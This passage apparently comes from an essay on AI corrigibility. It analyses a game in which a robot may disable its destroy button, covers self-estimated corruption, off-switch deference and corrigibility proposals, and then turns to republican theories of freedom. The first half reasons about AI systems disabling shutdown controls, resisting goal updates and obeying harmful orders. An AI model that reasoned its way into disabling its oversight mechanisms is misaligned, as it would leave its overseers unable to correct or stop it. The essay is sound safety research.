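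| Chance that the robot is hostile | Goals without the button | Goals with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 0.00125 | 99.89 | 99.89 |
| 0.01 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 |

The top row is the conditional score for a helpful robot, and the bottom row is the worst case over the two kinds of robot. An assistant that maximizes the worst case would keep the button however rarely robots turn hostile and however often people press it by mistake. But it would have no reason to stay in service, because destroying itself would also leave the person with 90 goals. If the policy set includes disabling the button, the worst case for any running robot is 10 goals, so the assistant would score higher by destroying itself at once. A small hedge avoids this result because the robot's likely help still counts.

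### Who sets the rate

A hedged robot's choice depends on a probability that someone has to supply. If the designers supply it, they need a lot of evidence to justify disabling the button. For example, to conclude with 95 percent confidence that $d$ is below 0.00125, they would need to observe about 2,400 robots of the same kind with none turning hostile. These cases would also have to be independent and resemble the robot's future situation.

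Letting the robot estimate its own corruption creates another problem, because the corruption may affect the estimate. Suppose the robot starts with a 1 percent chance of being corrupted and runs a self-check that detects 90 percent of corruptions and never gives a false alarm. Passing the check lowers the chance to 0.1 percent, just below the threshold of one in 800 (0.125 percent), so the robot disables the destroy button. If corruption also breaks the check half the time, the true chance after a pass is about 0.55 percent, and the button should have stayed enabled.

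The off-switch game has a similar weakness. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the robot's deference depends on calibrated uncertainty about its objective and on treating the human's interventions as reasonably rational. A robot that is wrongly sure of its goals, or that considers the person foolish, has less reason to leave the switch alone. Corruption could cause this overconfidence. It therefore seems safer for people to set a minimum rate that the robot can raise but not lower, though this would help only while the robot still acts on its objective.

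### Corrigibility as a separate target

Designers can also make accepting correction a goal in itself instead of hoping it follows from a power score. An AI that lets people correct, change or shut it down is called corrigible. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility the sole overriding objective of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. The model would aim to empower a designated person or group, the principal, to understand, guide and correct it. Potham also coauthored both papers on the button game.

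The objective of Heitzig and Potham's robot covers individual power, meaning the goals people can attain in the world, and the ability to switch the robot off is a small part of that. The objective of Potham and Harms's model is narrower and covers the principal's control over the model itself. The model protects itself only so that the principal still has a working tool, and a shutdown command immediately takes priority over self-protection. In the button game, it would therefore leave both buttons working for any values of $x$, $y$, $p$ and $q$.

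Potham and Harms illustrate the intended behavior with short stories, which could also serve as training material. In one, the principal orders an agent to shut itself off. The agent considers warning that it can't help while off, but is confident the principal knows this, so it shuts down without protest. In another, the order comes while the agent is painting a car, and it asks whether to stop immediately or put the paint away first. In a third, an agent crossing a street runs from a speeding car because damage would make it harder for the principal to correct it. In each story, the agent regards itself as a tool that may have flaws it cannot see, so it doesn't need to estimate its chance of corruption before accepting shutdown.

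This deference has drawbacks. If the principal presses the destroy button by mistake with probability 0.01 at each step, the robot has a 63 percent chance of being destroyed within 100 steps. *The Veto Variable* also cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. A corrigible agent could still warn the principal that a button is irreversible, but it would have to accept the principal's decision.

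The principal may also give harmful orders. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the agent warns that killing a burglar is irreversible and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but obeys when the principal insists. In another, it sets up a camera to photograph strangers without their consent. Heitzig and Potham's objective would at least count the burglar's loss of power. To limit such harm, Potham and Harms call for certified principals, audits, and technical limits that block some actions regardless of orders. With those limits, corrigibility would no longer be the only constraint on what the model does.

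Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and testing whether they comply with shutdown in varied situations. Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because a mostly corrigible model would help its principal find and fix its remaining flaws. *The Veto Variable* accepts that rewarding deference in training could plausibly make it stable, but warns of cases where the training fails to carry over to new situations. A model that fails to defer might also stop reporting its flaws, which would give the principal less chance to correct them.

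Designers might be able to combine a power score with corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates to its goal without giving up any reward. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, without planning further ahead. Since the predictions assume that no update will happen, the AI gains nothing by resisting one. Hudson found that such goals produced corrigible behavior in gridworlds and, when written into prompts, in language models.

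In the button game, a robot using this approach would compare its options as though nobody were going to press a button. Disabling the buttons would leave the person with 100 goals and enabling both would leave them with 102, so the robot would enable both. It would still use the power score to decide how to help, and it would keep the destroy button on without needing a corruption rate. But if corruption replaced the transformed goal with another one, the person would again need a button that the robot cannot disable.

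## Political freedom under a benevolent master

A button that a robot cannot disable protects a person whatever the robot's goals. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which includes Machiavelli and Madison, hold that freedom requires this kind of protection against other people. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes. Philip Pettit, a leading modern republican, considers her unfree because her options depend on the master's will. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that her freedom depends largely on how likely the master is to interfere. The two views can lead to very different conclusions about the same situation, as can the worst-case and conditional computations.

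### Protection from another person's will

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, call a person free in a choice to the extent that nobody has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it. Interference can be force, a penalty, a threat or a deception. Control has to come from outside the person who could interfere, so their kindness or belief that interference is wrong is not enough. The republican writer Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world" (quoted in Ingham and Lovett, 2019, *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*).

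Pettit also holds that some interference takes away no freedom. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she wants a drink immediately and Bob refuses to return the key, he blocks her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Simpson (2017) explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Bob would dominate her if he kept the key for his own reasons, even out of concern for her health.

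### Weighting options by the chance of interference

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, measures overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. A bandit who demands "your money or your life" leaves the victim free to keep the money and free to walk away, but not to do both. Each combination counts for less the more likely other people are to prevent it. If all combinations have equal weight, a simple version of the measure is

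$$F = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that others would make combination $i$ impossible if the person attempted it.

Suppose a slave could criticize her master on Monday, go to market on Tuesday and visit a friend on Wednesday. She would have seven possible combinations of one or more actions. If the master would certainly lock her up on Monday night for criticizing him, she could still do any one of the three, but she would lose the three combinations that include both criticism and a later outing, so $F$ would fall from 7 to 4. This would be true even if she never criticized him, because $p_i$ describes what would happen if she tried.

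The measure therefore captures much of what republicans object to. A slave who stays out of trouble by pleasing her master suffers no actual interference, but she has lost every combination of options in which she displeases him and goes unpunished. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, likewise argues that domination reduces overall liberty by removing combinations of options. Carter also counts a master's unused power as a loss of freedom, as long as there is some probability that he will use it.

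### A master almost certain never to interfere

If there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the master would prevent any given combination, $F$ is 6.993 out of 7, almost the same as with no master. For Pettit, the slave is still unfree in every one of these choices.

Kramer accepts the liberal verdict because such a master doesn't make anyone adjust their behavior. He gives the example of a recluse who is strong enough to exploit everyone nearby but firmly unwilling to do so. He argues that republicans would have to say this person severely curtails the neighbors' freedom, which he considers a distortion. Carter adds that it would be strange to call two people equally free when one is 99 percent certain to be prevented from doing something and the other only 1 percent certain. A drawback of this view, as Goldwater notes, is that it makes the slave's unfreedom depend on likelihood and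 contingent fact.

Pettit thinks the probability of interference is an inadequate measure of freedom, because it implies that a slave who successfully flattered her master would become freer. On his view, people can't make themselves free by pleasing the powerful. Carter and Kramer can answer that a slave who has to keep flattering her master has lost the option of speaking her mind. But if the master would stay kind however she behaved, their measure would show almost no loss of freedom, and Pettit would still call her unfree.

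Probability still has a role in Pettit's account. Lovett and Pettit want the chance of non-interference to be as high as possible under each attitude the master might take, however unlikely that attitude is. Suppose the master has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning hostile, and a hostile master blocks whatever the slave tries unless the law stops him. The table shows the slave's chance of carrying out a choice.

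| Protection | Averaged over the master's attitudes | If the master is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0% |
| A law that stops a hostile master 95 percent of the time | 99.995% | 95% |

The first column follows Carter's approach, and the second is a simple way to express what Lovett and Pettit ask for. The law barely changes the first column but greatly changes the second. The average better predicts what will happen to the slave, but it hardly shows whether her safety depends on the law or on the master's good mood.

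Under both approaches, masters would make people less free in most real cases, since there is usually some chance that people with unchecked power will use it. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that this agreement could mean that both sides are describing the same thing, or two things that tend to occur together. Kramer's recluse, who has power over others but is very unlikely to interfere with them, suggests the second.

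### Simpson's impossibility argument

If every possible interference counts against freedom, it is hard to see how anyone could be free. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can overpower him together, though none can alone. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the goodwill of each kind master. If all three are kind, two of them would have to turn against him instead of one, but he still depends on their goodwill. Since Pettit doesn't count kindness as protection, Simpson concludes that the masters jointly dominate the slave in both cases.

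Everyone lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. The state can punish attackers, but then something has to restrain the state, and Pettit relies on the people's readiness to resist it through votes, protests and, in the extreme case, revolution. The people have this power only together, and they have it before they organize. Simpson argues that this leaves nobody free. If an unorganized crowd's ability to act together is real enough to restrain a government, it is also real enough to dominate any individual. If it isn't real, nothing restrains the state, and the state dominates everyone.

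Kramer had made a similar argument in 2010 against the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds. Government officials could always act together to remove any option a person has, if necessary by killing the person. If an option counts as a freedom only when it doesn't depend on anyone else's will, nobody living under a government is free in any respect. Similarly, in the door game, worst-case empowerment fell to zero under both designs once the assistant could bar every exit.

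Simpson thinks social norms can't protect people without depending on someone's will, though he allows that machines might one day do so. Disapproval alone, he argues, doesn't deter many thieves or murderers, and somebody has to choose to impose the penalties that do. Pettit can't reply that mob attacks are rare, because he has ruled out improbability as a defense. Even in a community of saints, only conscience would hold people back. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's self-restraint.

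### Which possibilities count

Republicans have replied that only some groups count as having the power to interfere. Lovett and Pettit describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two random neighbors could attack her together only if both wanted to, each knew that the other did, and both knew of a plan, such as where to meet. Without that shared knowledge, they are only a potential team and don't dominate her. By contrast, white customers in a segregated café in the early twentieth century had the power to throw out a Black customer, whether or not they used it, because they all knew that the others would help. Citizens can have the shared knowledge they need to resist an abusive government without having what they would need to attack a random individual. Lovett and Pettit add that the norms that unite people against abuse would make such an attack harder to organize.

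Ingham and Lovett make the point with a small game in which two strangers can stop a traveler only if both join in. Suppose each stranger loses 1 by joining and gains 5 if they stop the traveler.

| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 4 | −1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

If each stranger expects the other to stay out, both stay out, even if success is worth 500 instead of 5. Ingham and Lovett conclude that such a pair lacks the ability to interfere, however much they want to. But the game has another equilibrium, in which each expects the other to join and both do. Ingham and Lovett's reply therefore covers every change in what the strangers want, but holds their expectations of each other fixed. Simpson could fairly ask why a change in expectations shouldn't count too, since mobs do sometimes form among strangers. Lovett and Pettit concede that a slave may have good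 reason to fear masters who could easily become a capable team. They attribute this fear to the probability that such a team will form, so likelihood still matters for groups that don't yet have the power to interfere.

Ingham and Lovett also limit which desires count. A housemate could in principle want to hold someone captive so badly that prison would be no deterrent. Such a desire is "ignorable" if nobody would act differently once its absence became common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew the housemate didn't have it, everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on. By this standard, the law can protect people adequately without stopping every conceivable criminal.

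The standard depends on more than low probability. Ingham and Lovett consider a wife whose husband has a legal right to stop her from working. She may be certain that he would never use it, but employers who are less sure won't try to recruit her, so she has less reason to learn a trade. If everyone knew that he would never object, she and the employers would behave differently. His possible objection therefore isn't ignorable, and he dominates her.

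They say the same of the benevolent master, given the usual background to slavery. But their definition seems to imply, though they don't say so, that a slave counts as free of domination by a particular master if it is already common knowledge that he will never interfere. Announcing it again would change nothing, so his possible hostility is ignorable. In this most extreme version of the test case, their measure would match Kramer's view rather than Sidney's.

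### Freedom as independence

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, agree with republicans that freedom requires constraints to be absent robustly, across a range of possible circumstances, but agree with liberals that moral judgments shouldn't decide what counts as a constraint. A just law that citizens control could therefore still reduce freedom on their view, but not on Pettit's.

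According to Ingham and Lovett, List and Valentini prefer to look at the size and shape of the set of possible worlds in which a person faces no constraint, rather than sort choices into free and unfree. This would allow comparisons that can't be made from the worst case alone. For example, a slave whom only a cruel master would stop has more freedom than one whom an irritable master would also stop, although both have none in the worst case. It is hard to decide which possible worlds to include and how to compare sets when neither contains the other.

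Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, object that if the mere possibility of a constraint takes away freedom, unfreedom is everywhere. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, also considers freedom as independence impossible. He thinks republican freedom might be possible, but finds its standard of protection too vague to say definitely. Carter and Shnayderman's objection counts against treating independence as all-or-nothing. It has less force against comparing degrees of independence, since two people can both fall short of full independence by very different amounts.

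### Measurement and moral status

Several of these arguments affect how to compute empowerment. Carter's point about combinations shows that counting options one at a time can miss the effect of a threat. Simpson's argument shows that a measure with no limit on possible interference would give a slave and a citizen the same score, so it would be useless for comparing them. The replies to Simpson suggest limiting possible interference to what people could actually coordinate to do. The flattery argument shows that the slave loses options whenever the master's kindness depends on how the slave behaves.

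When the master's kindness is unconditional, the remaining complaint is mainly about status. Simpson is sympathetic to a view he finds in Kramer and Niko Kolodny, that such a relationship is wrong because one person is subordinate to another, not because the slave has less freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, discusses Kolodny's contrast between the two ills and agrees that both matter only insofar as individual people are the victims. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, proposes that domination lowers the value of a person's freedom rather than its quantity. If either diagnosis is right, Carter's measure could correctly place the slave of a reliably kind master at 6.993 out of 7, and her position would still be objectionable.

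Gädeke (2019) reserves the term "domination" for power that rests on social structures, such as a husband's legal authority, and excludes the opportunistic power of someone like a mugger. Lovett and Pettit count the mugger as dominating too. The distinction may matter for what a society owes the victim, but it doesn't affect the victim's chance of getting home safely.
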